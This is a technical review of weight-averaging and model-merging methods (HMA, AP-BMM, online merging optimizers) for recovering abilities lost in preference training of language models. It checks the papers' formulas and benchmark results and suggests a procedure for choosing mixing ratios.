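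In this theory, an input is a collection of features, such as an animal's shape and the texture of its fur. A model consists of a selector Φ, which marks each feature with 1 (used) or 0 (ignored), and a linear classifier $w$, which turns the sum of the used features into a score for each class. For any given class, each feature indicates the correct class with probability $1 - p$ and otherwise a class drawn at random. Model $f_a$ is trained for task $a$ and $f_b$ for task $b$. Each uses $n$ features, $n_o of which are common to both. The merged model $f_{\text{avg}}$ averages the two selectors and the two classifiers.

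The benefit of merging, ξ, is

$$\xi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A_a(f_{\text{avg}}) - A_a(f_a) + A_b(f_{\text{avg}}) - A_b(f_b)\big)$$

where $A_a(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on task $a$, and $A_b(f)$ its accuracy on task $b$. A positive ξ means that the merged model beats the two specialists, on average, each at its own task. This is a higher bar than the straight line. By analogy, task $a$ stands for the ability benchmarks and $f_a$ for the SFT model, while task $b$ stands for reward and $f_b$ for the aligned model.

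Proposition 5.1 compares two extreme cases. In the first, the tasks have the same $K$ classes, and the benefit is $\xi^{(1)}$. In the second, they have no classes in common, and the benefit is $\xi^{(2)}$. The proposition states that the first benefit is never smaller than the second:

$$\xi^{(1)} - \xi^{(2)} = F_p(s_{\text{merged}}) - F_p(s_{\text{single}}) \ge 0$$

Here $s_{\text{single}} = (1-p)\sqrt{n}$ is the strength of a single model's evidence, and $s_{\text{merged}} = (1-p)\,n\,\sqrt{2/(n+n_o)}$ is the strength of the merged model's. The function $F_p(x)$ gives the accuracy for evidence of strength $x$, and it increases with $x$. This accuracy is the probability that the right class outscores all $K-1$ others when the gaps between its score and theirs follow a normal distribution with mean $x$ and a spread that depends on $p$ and $K$. In the proof, $\xi^{(2)}$ is zero, so the right-hand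 side is the gain from merging when the tasks have the same classes.

Suppose each model has $n = 16$ features, $n_o = 4$ of them shared, and $p = 0.5$. A single model has an evidence strength of $0.5 \times \sqrt{16} = 2.00$. For the merged model, the formula gives $0.5 \times 16 \times \sqrt{2/20} = 2.53$. With two classes, merging raises accuracy from 99.0% to 99.8%. If the models share all 16 features, the strength stays at 2.00 and merging gives no gain, because neither model has a feature that the other lacks.

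However, the printed formula seems to describe averaging the two models' outputs instead of their weights. When outputs are averaged, a shared feature counts twice as much as any other, because both models use it. Under Lin and colleagues' definition of merging, a shared feature has double weight in the averaged selector and double weight again in the averaged classifier, so it counts four times as much. Up to a common scale, the merged model's evidence then has a mean of $(1-p)\big(2(n-n_o) + 4n_o\big)$ and a variance proportional to $2(n-n_o) + 16n_o$. Dividing the mean by the square root of that variance term gives a strength of

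$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,(n+n_o)}{\sqrt{n+7n_o}}$$

The table compares the two formulas for $n = 16$ and $p = 0.5$.

| Shared features | Single model | Merged, printed formula | Merged, from the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 1.98 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the definition's weighting, most of the gain disappears once the models share a quarter of their features. If they share more than half but not all, merging makes accuracy slightly worse, contrary to the proposition. Preference training starts from the SFT model, so the aligned model probably shares most of its features. Feature diversity is therefore a weaker explanation for before-and-after averaging than the printed result implies.

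The proof also covers a much simpler model than a transformer. It assumes one layer of features, a linear classifier, little noise, and orthogonal features, so evidence from one feature never overlaps with evidence from another. It also implies that merging models for two unrelated tasks does not lower accuracy on either one. Averaging halves the scores of all the classes in a task, which does not change which one is highest, and classes from different tasks never compete in the proof. A language model writes every answer with the same vocabulary, so the SFT model's habits compete with the aligned model's. Because the theory contains no trade-off between the tasks, it cannot predict the shape of a reward-tax front.

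### Averaging one group of layers at a time

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers classification with a single layer of features, and they apply it to deep networks by analogy. The layers nearest the input capture basic features, such as word meanings, that are useful for almost any task. The ability benchmarks and the preference task look similar at those layers, so averaging there should be closer to the favorable first case.

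To test this, they divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into an input group (layers 1 to 8), a middle group (9 to 17) and an output group (18 to 26). They averaged one group at a time with the SFT model and kept the aligned model's weights in the other two. Averaging the input group raised both the reward and the benchmark scores above those of the aligned model. Averaging either of the other groups raised one and lowered the other. The gain from the input layers also appeared in models trained with DPO and PPO, and the larger Zephyr model showed similar trends across the layer groups. Because the groups differed, they fit a separate mixing ratio for each.

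The experiment is useful evidence about where to average, but weaker evidence for the feature-diversity theory. The theory requires the two models to have similar tasks and use different features. Measurements by Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the features are least likely to differ near the input. They compared a pretrained image network with a version fine-tuned on chest X-rays, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical features. The score was 0.62 in the first layer and fell steadily to 0.05 in the last group of layers. If language models behave similarly, the input layers best meet the theory's condition of similar tasks but least meet its condition of different features.

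A simpler explanation is that preference training changed the input layers more than was useful. Suppose the reward in the one-weight example is highest at λ = 0.9 instead of 1. Preference training has then moved the weight too far, and moving it back to 0.9 improves both the reward and the capability. The same thing could happen in some layers but not others.

The two explanations predict different results as the SFT model's share of the input layers grows. If diversity explains the gain, a mixture of the two models should work best, because each contributes something. If preference training mostly damaged those layers, restoring the SFT model's input layers should work about as well as averaging them.

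### Theory from 2025 and 2026

In the more recent *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier report several merges that are more accurate than both of their parents, but say they have no formal theory of why these keep appearing. They suggest informally that instruction tuning pushes a model into a narrow minimum, where it becomes overconfident, and that averaging moves it back towards the broader basin of the pretrained model. They cite Frankle and colleagues for the claim that a fine-tuned model stays linearly connected to its starting point, but those experiments compared two copies of an image classifier with each other. Wortsman and colleagues' results are more directly relevant, but they also come from image models.

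*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) analyzes more realistic networks than the linear classifier in Proposition 5.1. It covers adding and subtracting weight differences in transformers with nonlinear layers. However, it addresses editing a model for particular tasks, not the tradeoff between reward and retained ability.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account for a narrower problem. As supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems continues, a model becomes more likely to solve a problem in one attempt (Pass@1) but less likely to solve it at least once in $k$ attempts (Pass@k), because its attempts become too similar. Averaging the weights of the latest checkpoint with those of an early one recovered nearly all of the lost Pass@k and also improved Pass@1.

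Dang and colleagues explain this by how success is spread over problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding within $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-q)^k$. A model that always solves one problem and never solves another averages 50% on Pass@1, and extra attempts do not help it. A model with a 50% chance on each problem has the same Pass@1, but its Pass@4 is 94%. A high Pass@k therefore requires both a high average success rate and a small spread between problems. They found that averaging checkpoints can improve both at once, whereas raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, improves one but worsens the other.

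## How should the mixing ratio be chosen, and should it differ by layer?

Plain averaging has a single setting, λ, and trying ten values takes ten evaluations. Giving each layer its own ratio allows far more merges, and some of them may be better than any plain average. But a model with 26 layers and ten possible ratios per layer has 10²⁶ combinations, so the search needs some rule for what to try. Mixing SFT weights into only the input layers had improved both reward and ability, which gave Lin and colleagues reason to think the search was worthwhile.

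They first tried uneven ratios by hand. They started with the same ratio in the input, middle and output groups, with λ at 0.8, 0.7 or 0.6, then moved either the output group alone or the middle and output groups together 0.1 closer to the aligned model. (These λ values again treat their α as the SFT model's share.) Some of these merges beat the plain-averaging curve, and some did so consistently across benchmarks. Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA) automates the choice of ratios.

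### How HMA fits the ratios

The method starts with a finished SFT model and a finished aligned model.

1. Split the transformer's layers into *K* consecutive groups. The default is three.
2. Fix the average of the *K* ratios, for example at 0.8. The groups may differ as long as they keep this average.
3. Have the aligned model answer prompts from its preference-training data. Take the 5,000 answers with the highest reward and sample about 2,000 of them.
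4. Adjust the *K* ratios to make those answers as probable as possible under the merged model. The parents' weights stay fixed.

The aim is to maximize the reward of the merged model's own answers, but doing so directly would require another round of reinforcement learning. Maximizing the likelihood of the stored answers is a substitute that takes less compute.

To keep the average fixed in step 4, the team gave each group a number $s_k$ that can take any value and converted these numbers into ratios. Let $u_k = 1 - \lambda_k$ be the SFT model's share in group $k$, and $\bar u$ the required average share. Then

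$$u_k = K\bar u\,\frac{\sigma(s_k)+\epsilon}{\sum_j (\sigma(s_j)+\epsilon)}$$

where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger $\epsilon$ keeps the ratios closer together.

Take $K = 3$ and an average SFT share of 0.2, so the three shares must sum to 0.6. Suppose the fit gives $\sigma(s_k)$ values of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 for the input, middle and output groups, with $\epsilon = 0$. These sum to 1.5, so the groups get a half, a third and a sixth of the 0.6. Their SFT shares are therefore 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their λ values are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With $\epsilon = 1$, the same $s_k$ would give much more even SFT shares of about 0.23, 0.20 and 0.17.

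If the loss of likelihood were $2u_1^2 + 3u_2^2 + 6u_3^2$, for example, the fit would give 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The output group gets the least SFT weight because the stored answers are most sensitive to changes there. Equal shares of 0.2 would reduce the likelihood by 0.44, while the uneven shares would reduce it by 0.36, the smallest loss possible with an average share of 0.2.

The formula above includes a factor of $K$ that is missing from the one Lin and colleagues printed. Without it, the shares sum to $\bar u$ instead of averaging $\bar u$. In the example, they would be 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03, and the merged model would be much closer to the aligned model than intended. The range the paper gives for the ratios has the same error, since it follows from the version without $K$. Anyone implementing HMA from the paper should check that the shares average $\bar u$.

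### Does fixing the average ratio fix the tax?

HMA has to fix the average ratio because the fit would otherwise push every ratio towards λ = 1. The aligned model generated the answers used in the fit, and on average no other model can assign a higher log-probability to a model's own samples. Keeping only high-reward answers weakens this argument slightly. In effect, HMA uses more of the SFT weights where they change the aligned model's answers least.

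The fit doesn't measure the abilities that merging is supposed to recover. Lin and colleagues assume that forgetting will stay about the same if the average ratio stays the same and there are only a few groups. Whether it does depends on where preference training caused the forgetting. The table shows how much of the aligned model's tax would remain if each group's contribution shrank with the square of λ, as in the one-weight example.

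| Where the damage is | Plain averaging (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | HMA (0.7, 0.8, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the groups | 64% | 65% |
| Only in the input layers | 64% | 49% |
| Only in the output layers | 64% | 81% |

In the extreme case where preference training left one group of layers unchanged, HMA could put as much of the SFT share as possible into that group without lowering the likelihood. The average ratio would still be 0.8, but this part of the SFT share would recover no ability, because the two models' weights in that group would be identical. A better constraint might measure how far each group moves back towards the SFT model, so that a group that preference training barely changed would count for little.

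The paper's own results contradict the assumption. When the team raised $K$ from 3 to 6 and 9 at the same nominal average, reward rose and reading comprehension fell. The trade-off curve got slightly worse, though it remained better than that of plain averaging. They attribute this to overfitting, since more ratios allow a closer fit to the high-reward answers.

The missing factor of $K$ could produce the same pattern. If the team's code followed the printed formula, a nominal SFT share of 0.2 would average 0.067 with three groups and 0.022 with nine. Raising $K$ would then move the merged model towards the aligned model, which should raise reward and lower ability even without overfitting. Checking the released code would help distinguish the two explanations.

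The published training settings are also puzzling. Training makes one pass over the answers in batches of one, with a learning rate of 0.00002 for models aligned by rejection sampling. With an Adam-type optimizer, the usual choice for language models, each update moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate. About 2,000 updates would therefore move $s_k$ by only 0.04, which would change $\sigma(s_k)$ from 0.50 to 0.51. The ratios would then depend almost entirely on their starting values. A replication should report the fitted ratios and show that training changed them.

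### How much do separate ratios add?

In Lin and colleagues' plots, HMA improved on the plain-averaging front for models trained with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. This is a comparison of ability at equal reward, so it doesn't depend on the nominal average being right. But HMA had more chances to find a good merge because it has settings to tune that plain averaging lacks. The team tried ten values of $\epsilon$ and kept the best model, and they also tested an extra penalty to hold the middle layers near the average.

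They also evaluated HMA on two 7-billion-parameter models using AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions for testing chat models. The win rate is the percentage of the model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading comprehension (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β, unmerged | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
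| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, unmerged | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score went up, but a win rate near 8% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about one point. The results are therefore consistent with merging having no effect on the win rate, which would still be a good outcome given the gains in reading. For Zephyr-7B-β, the gain of about 1.5 points is roughly a third of the gap to the SFT model. This is more than expected from an average SFT share of 0.067, so the code may have held the average at 0.2 instead.

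This table supports merging but doesn't show that separate ratios help, because it compares HMA only with the unmerged model. The team left out plain averaging because they had a limited GPT-4 quota, and a plain average at λ = 0.8 might have done just as well. The direct comparison on Zephyr-7B-β is a plot of scores from the preference model PairRM, where HMA does somewhat better than plain averaging at six nominal ratios.

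An alternative to HMA is to fit the ratios directly to the abilities. *AdaMerging* (2023) learned a ratio for every layer when combining image classifiers trained for different tasks. It needed no labels because it used the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of how uncertain they are) in place of the prediction error. Entropy and error were strongly correlated on all eight tasks tested.

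Lin and colleagues adapted this method to the alignment tax. They fitted all 26 layer ratios to labelled reading-comprehension data and found that the merged model did poorly on common-sense tests. They conclude that fitting to one ability does not preserve others, and note that some abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, have no obvious training set.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. AdaMerging used 26 ratios and HMA used three, and HMA had already performed worse with more ratios. Common sense was also an odd choice for the second ability, since preference training had hardly changed it. Translation would have been a more informative test because the loss there was large.

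### Searching with both scores

HMA fits its ratios to the aligned model's answers, and AdaMerging fits them to the ability being tested, so neither fits to both sides of the trade-off. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BAMBO*, use scores for both sides to search for a whole Pareto front, a set of merged models with the best available trade-offs. Their first version, from December 2025, described layer-by-layer search as computationally intractable and grouped the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B into six blocks. A revised version used one ratio per layer with a better search method, AP-BMM (asynchronous prior-guided Bayesian model merging).

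The two parent models are Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which answers more briefly. The first score is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME25 (competition mathematics). The second is the number of tokens generated, a measure of inference compute. Neither score measures reward, and neither parent is the other's SFT model, so the experiment does not measure the alignment tax, but it tests a search method that could be useful for addressing it.

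AP-BMM uses Bayesian optimization, which suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or compute. After testing a few sets of ratios, it fits a statistical model that predicts both scores for untested sets and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. AP-BMM then tests the set expected to increase the front's hypervolume most, updates the predictions and repeats.

Hypervolume measures how much of the plot a front dominates, relative to a chosen reference point. In the earlier table of invented models, the front consists of A (reward 1, score 60), B (2, 58) and D (3, 54). With the reference point at reward 0 and score 50, they dominate an area of 10 + 8 + 4 = 22. A new model with reward 2.5 and score 57 would raise the area to 23.5.

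With 36 ratios and only a few dozen trials, the search needs an initial estimate of which layers matter. AP-BMM compares the parents' weights and their activations on reasoning prompts, and initially assumes that the scores depend more on layers where the parents differ more, which were mostly in the middle and later parts of the network. It also starts a new trial as soon as a GPU is free, taking into account the trials still running. On four RTX 4090 cards, 32 trials took 9.8 hours, compared with 15.7 hours for a standard Bayesian search that waits for each batch to finish.

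Each layer-by-layer method had 40 evaluations, including the same eight starting points. Each whole-model recipe had 80.

| Method | Ratios | Evaluations | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-BMM | One per layer | 40 | 1.33 |
| AP-BMM without the layer comparison | One per layer | 40 | 1.15 |
| Standard Bayesian search | One per layer | 40 | 1.13 |
| Breadcrumbs | One for the model | 80 | 1.09 |
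| Task arithmetic | One for the model | 80 | 0.71 |
| DARE | One for the model | 80 | 0.67 |
| TIES | One for the model | 80 | 0.36 |

Task arithmetic adds scaled weight differences to a base model. Breadcrumbs does the same after removing the largest and smallest changes in each layer. Using a separate ratio for each layer did much better than task arithmetic, the simplest whole-model recipe. But the standard layer-by-layer search was only about 4% ahead of Breadcrumbs, so most of AP-BMM's lead over Breadcrumbs came from its search method. Chen and colleagues ran each search with a single random seed, so it is unclear how much of these gaps is due to chance.

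One AP-BMM merge scored 69% on GPQA-Diamond with about 5,300 tokens per question, and 73% on AIME25 with about 9,700. It kept 98% of the Thinking model's advantage in accuracy and 73% of the Instruct model's saving in tokens. If accuracy and token savings traded off linearly between the two parents, these percentages would add up to 100%, but here they add up to 171%.

The size of that gain is uncertain because the team used the same two tests to guide the search and to report the results. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a score of 73% has a standard error of about 8 points, and the best score among 40 merges will be partly due to luck. In the first version of the study, a whole-model Breadcrumbs merge had the highest AIME25 score, at 90%. The best block-by-block merge scored 87%, a difference of one problem.

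Using reward instead of token count would add another difficulty, because a search over dozens of ratios may find merges that the reward model scores too highly.

### A procedure for choosing the ratio

The evidence favors starting with one ratio for the whole model and adding others only if they improve the results. The following procedure is a suggestion based on these experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

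Choosing the mixing ratio requires a validation set, and checking the choice requires a test set. These should not overlap with each other or with the training data. Both need prompts for measuring reward and questions for measuring ability. Reward should be scored by a judge that was not used in preference training. The ability tests should include tasks where the model writes its own answer, such as translation, since these showed the largest losses. At least one ability should appear only in the test set, to catch the problem that Lin and colleagues found with AdaMerging.

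**The minimum reward should be set before looking at any merges.** One useful way is to decide how often the judge may prefer the unmerged model. If 55% of the time is acceptable, and reward differences represent log-odds, the reward can drop by at most ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points.

A useful sweep of the mixing ratio λ covers 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The endpoints should reproduce the two parents' known scores, and comparing 0.2 with 0.8 will show whether the code has swapped the models. The sweep should use the same prompts for every merge and include the standard error of each merge's difference from the aligned model.

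**The best choice is the merge with the highest ability among those that safely meet the minimum reward.** In this invented example, the aligned model has a reward of 3.00, the minimum is 2.80, and each difference has a standard error of 0.04. The fourth column subtracts two standard errors.

| λ | Reward | Ability score | Cautious reward estimate | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (aligned model) | 3.00 | 54.0 | – | yes |
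| 0.9 | 2.98 | 55.1 | 2.90 | yes |
| 0.8 | 2.92 | 56.2 | 2.84 | yes |
| 0.7 | 2.82 | 57.1 | 2.74 | no |
| 0.6 | 2.68 | 57.8 | 2.60 | no |

The choice is λ = 0.8. The measured reward at 0.7 is above the minimum, but the margin is too small to rely on. More validation prompts would reduce the standard error and might make 0.7 acceptable.

With three groups of layers, a few uneven ratios are worth trying: (0.8, 0.8, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.9, 0.9), which follow the patterns that Lin and colleagues tried by hand, and (0.7, 0.8, 0.9), which keeps the average at 0.8. Each is worth keeping only if its gain in ability over the plain-averaging curve, measured at the same reward rather than at the same average ratio, is larger than the noise. A search over every layer makes sense only with a much larger validation set, because each extra ratio makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the data.

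The test set is best used once, to compare the chosen merge with both parent models. If the merge's reward falls below the minimum, the next step is to move to a higher λ and check that model on fresh prompts, because choosing again with the same test set would turn it into a second validation set.

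## Is it better to merge during training than once at the end?

Unlike a single merge at the end, merging during preference training gives later updates a chance to recover reward lost in the merge. In 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team merged at every update, in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, and a Google DeepMind team merged after each round of several thousand updates. Both report better results than ordinary preference training. However, the Qwen team's merging term is so small that it probably can't explain their gains, and the DeepMind team mostly measured distance from the SFT model, not lost abilities. Neither result shows that merging during training reduces the alignment tax more than merging once at the end.

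### Merging at every update

An optimizer turns each gradient into a small change, Δθ, which it adds to the weights. The Qwen team wanted to combine each change with some of what the model had learned in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They represent what it learned as the difference between the SFT model's weights and the pretrained base model's, $\tau = \theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$.

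They started with an exact merge of the SFT model and the model in training, repeated after every update. With DARE's random dropping, the merge is

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,F\big(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta\theta\big) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

where $t$ counts the updates, $F$ drops some of the entries and $\alpha$ is the weight of the SFT model. If $F$ keeps every entry, the base cancels out:

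$$\theta^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\big(\theta^{(t-1)} + \Delta\theta\big) + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}}$$

One way to merge during training is plain averaging after each step. After the usual update, the weights move a fraction α of the way back to the SFT model's weights. The effect is close to that of the L2 penalty in Lin and colleagues' experiments, which also pulls the weights towards the SFT model throughout training.

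The exact merge was unstable and hard to make converge. The team does not explain why, but dropping entries at random is a likely cause. $F$ acts on the whole difference between the model in training and the base, which includes almost everything learned in supervised fine-tuning. If $F$ keeps a random half of the entries at each update, only an eighth survive three updates, and the rest move back towards the pretrained base. DARE normally scales up the surviving entries to compensate, but repeating this over three updates would make them eight times too large.

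The team therefore restricted the dropping to the new change and the SFT term:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

They also left out the scaling because it harmed numerical stability over many steps. The optimizer no longer has to keep the base model in memory, but it still has to keep τ, which has as many entries as the model.

The team presents this as a relaxation of the exact merge, but it can move the weights in the opposite direction. Suppose a weight is 0 in the base model and 1 in the SFT model, so τ = 1, and preference training has moved it to 1.5. With α = 0.1 and no new gradient, the exact merge moves the weight back to 1.45, while the relaxed update moves it to 1.6, further from the SFT model. This is because the relaxed update moves the weights in the direction of supervised fine-tuning at every step, whatever their current values.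 It helps to restore the SFT model only where preference training has undone part of the fine-tuning, for example by moving the weight from 1 back to 0.7.

The optimizer has two versions. OnDARE drops entries at random, as DARE does, while OnTIES keeps the largest entries and resolves sign conflicts, as TIES does. The table shows one step worked through with α = 0.1 and half of the entries kept.

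| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Δθ from the optimizer | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| τ, the SFT weight difference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| OnDARE: kept part of Δθ, times 0.9 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.009 | 0 |
| OnDARE: kept part of τ, times 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| OnDARE: new weights | 0.536 | −0.200 | 1.014 | 0.330 |
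| OnTIES: kept part of Δθ, times 0.9 | 0.036 | 0 | 0 | −0.027 |
| OnTIES: kept part of τ, times 0.1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| OnTIES: new weights | 0.556 | −0.200 | 1.000 | 0.330 |

In OnTIES, the two changes to entry 4 conflict. The SFT term is slightly larger, so the weight rises by 0.030 and the optimizer's own change has no effect. This example uses an α of 0.1 to make the arithmetic easy to follow, but the Qwen team's experiments used values between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴.

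### The DPO experiments

The team tested the method mainly with DPO. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked. The starting models were SFT versions of Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-7B, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Meta had given the Llama model preference training before release, so it is not strictly an SFT model.

Twelve benchmarks measured ability in seven categories: mathematics, code, instruction-following, reading comprehension, knowledge, function calling (whether the model writes correct calls to software tools) and code-switching (whether its answer stays in one language). The benchmark average gives each category equal weight. GPT-4 models judged the answers on two preference tests, MT-Bench, which uses grades from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which here uses a win rate corrected for answer length.

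The baselines included a retuned KL penalty and gradient dropout, which updates only a random part of the weights at each step. The team tried five merging weights for the offline merges, and for DARE and TIES it also tried three values for the fraction of entries to keep.

| Method | Benchmark average: Qwen 1.8B | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | MT-Bench: Qwen 1.8B | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
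| Starting model | 41.8 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 4.37 | 6.97 | 7.97 |
| Plain DPO (AdamW optimizer) | 41.8 | 58.4 | 58.0 | 4.59 | 7.18 | 8.04 |
| DPO, retuned KL penalty | 42.2 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 4.59 | 6.95 | 8.12 |
| DPO, gradient dropout | 42.1 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 4.62 | 7.07 | 8.18 |
| Offline merge, linear | 42.0 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 4.56 | 6.90 | 8.15 |
| Offline merge, DARE | 42.0 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 4.68 | 7.05 | 8.18 |
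| Offline merge, TIES | 41.7 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 4.49 | 6.97 | 8.05 |
| OnTIES | 42.1 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 4.74 | 7.10 | 8.20 |
| OnDARE | 42.3 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 4.83 | 7.30 | 8.23 |

OnDARE has the highest benchmark average and the highest MT-Bench score on all three models, ahead of every offline merge. That consistency counts in its favor, but many of the margins are small. The team estimates that the judge's noise on MT-Bench has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07. OnDARE's gains over plain DPO (0.24, 0.12 and 0.19) all exceed 0.07, although the smallest is less than twice that. The estimate also covers only the judge's inconsistency, and repeating the training with a different random seed would add more variation.

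The noise in each AlpacaEval score is about 0.5 points, or about 0.7 for the difference between two scores. OnDARE gained 0.05 points on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.28 on the 7-billion one, both well within the noise. The best AlpacaEval score for the larger Qwen model, 12.92, came from a simple moving average of the weights during training. OnTIES scored 12.57 and OnDARE 11.94.

The paper's main results and appendix disagree about which variant did better on AlpacaEval for Llama-3. In the main results, OnDARE gains 1.57 points over plain DPO's 24.10 (to 25.67) and OnTIES gains 0.84 (to 24.94). The text also gives 1.57 for OnDARE. The appendix swaps the two scores, though all the other Llama-3 scores for the two variants match. It also lists the variants in the opposite order for Llama-3 than for the other models, so someone may have moved the rows without moving the last column.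 The two scores are only about one standard deviation apart, so they would not establish which variant is better even if the labels were certain.

The offline merges give mixed support to the claim that merging after training lowers reward. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, all three scored 1.35 to 1.65 points lower than plain DPO on AlpacaEval. On Llama-3, all three scored slightly higher than plain DPO on both preference tests. The team reports only one merge per recipe, so the results don't show how much ability each method keeps at equal reward.

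### Was there a tax to remove?

With plain DPO, the benchmark average stayed level on the smallest of the three models and rose by 1.1 and 0.3 points on the other two. On average, there was no alignment tax for merging to reduce, so OnDARE's higher averages are extra gains. However, each model did lose points in two individual categories.

| Model and category | Starting model | Plain DPO | Linear merge | OnDARE |
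|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, reading comprehension | 52.2 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 55.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B, function calling | 70.8 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 7B, code | 23.0 | 22.1 | 24.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen 7B, code-switching | 75.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3 8B, code | 39.5 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, code-switching | 41.8 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 48.0 |

OnDARE recovered more than the full loss in three of the six cases and nearly all of it in a fourth. It made the loss worse in the other two, function calling on the small Qwen model and code on Llama-3. The linear merge recovered almost all of the lost function-calling performance.

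The code-switching category has a large effect on the averages, although it has only 244 queries (113 translations and 131 open-ended questions, most of them in Chinese). On Llama-3, OnDARE passed 16 more of these queries than plain DPO, which accounts for about two-thirds of its lead in the benchmark average. Most of the rest comes from function calling, and the other five categories almost cancel out. Code-switching also largely explains why the linear merge's Llama-3 average, 56.8, is below those of both models it combined. The linear merge failed 11 more of these queries than plain DPO. A score near 45% on 244 queries has a standard error of about 3 points, so differences of this size could easily change in a repeat.

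These experiments were a weak test of whether merging recovers from a tax, because the models had lost little. No category fell by more than 3.3 points, which was eight queries in code-switching on the larger Qwen model. Lin and colleagues' small model, by comparison, lost most of its translation score.

### How much of the SFT model does the optimizer add?

With 61,000 pairs in batches of 128, one pass over the data takes about 480 updates. At α = 5 × 10⁻⁷, a value that the team singles out in its discussion, the SFT terms from one pass add up to at most

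$$480 \times 5\times 10^{-7} = 0.00024$$

of the SFT weight difference. Even this is too high, because it assumes that $F$ keeps every entry. If $F$ keeps 1% of them without scaling them up, the expected total is 0.0000024. If a weight moved by 0.001 during supervised fine-tuning, the optimizer would move it by about 0.0000000024 over the whole pass.

An addition this small may be lost to rounding. For that weight, the SFT term in any one update is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near 0.02, neighboring numbers in the usual 32-bit format are about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so adding the SFT term to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. In OnTIES, the optimizer's own changes would also determine the sign in nearly every conflict, because they are far larger than the SFT term. As printed, both optimizers are therefore almost the same as training with most of each update dropped.

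The training script in the code repository for *Online Merging Optimizers*, by Lu, Yu and colleagues, uses an even smaller α, 10⁻⁷, and keeps 1% of entries. It makes two passes over the data on eight GPUs with one pair each, so its batches are smaller than the paper's and it performs about 15,000 updates in total. Even over that many updates, the expected sum of the SFT terms is only about 0.000015 of the SFT weight difference.

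The paper's test of α, which used OnDARE on the smallest Qwen model, does not fit this arithmetic. The second column of the table gives the total for one pass with no dropping.

| α | Share of τ added in one pass | Benchmark average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.048 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.024 | 37.2 | 3.13 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0048 | 40.1 | 4.37 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0024 | 41.8 | 4.66 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00048 | 41.6 | 4.76 |
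| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00024 | 40.1 | 4.79 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.000048 | 39.2 | 4.85 |

At α = 10⁻⁴, the model fell to the lowest possible MT-Bench grade. According to the printed formula, OnDARE had moved it at most about 5% further along the line from the base model to the SFT model. A change that small seems unlikely to ruin a model, so either α does more in the code than in the formula, or something else went wrong in those runs. The code could add the SFT term before AdamW rescales the update, which would make that term much larger. The training script turns merging on through a variable named USE_EMA, after the exponential moving average, which may be another clue. A replication should start by checking what α multiplies in the optimizer's code.

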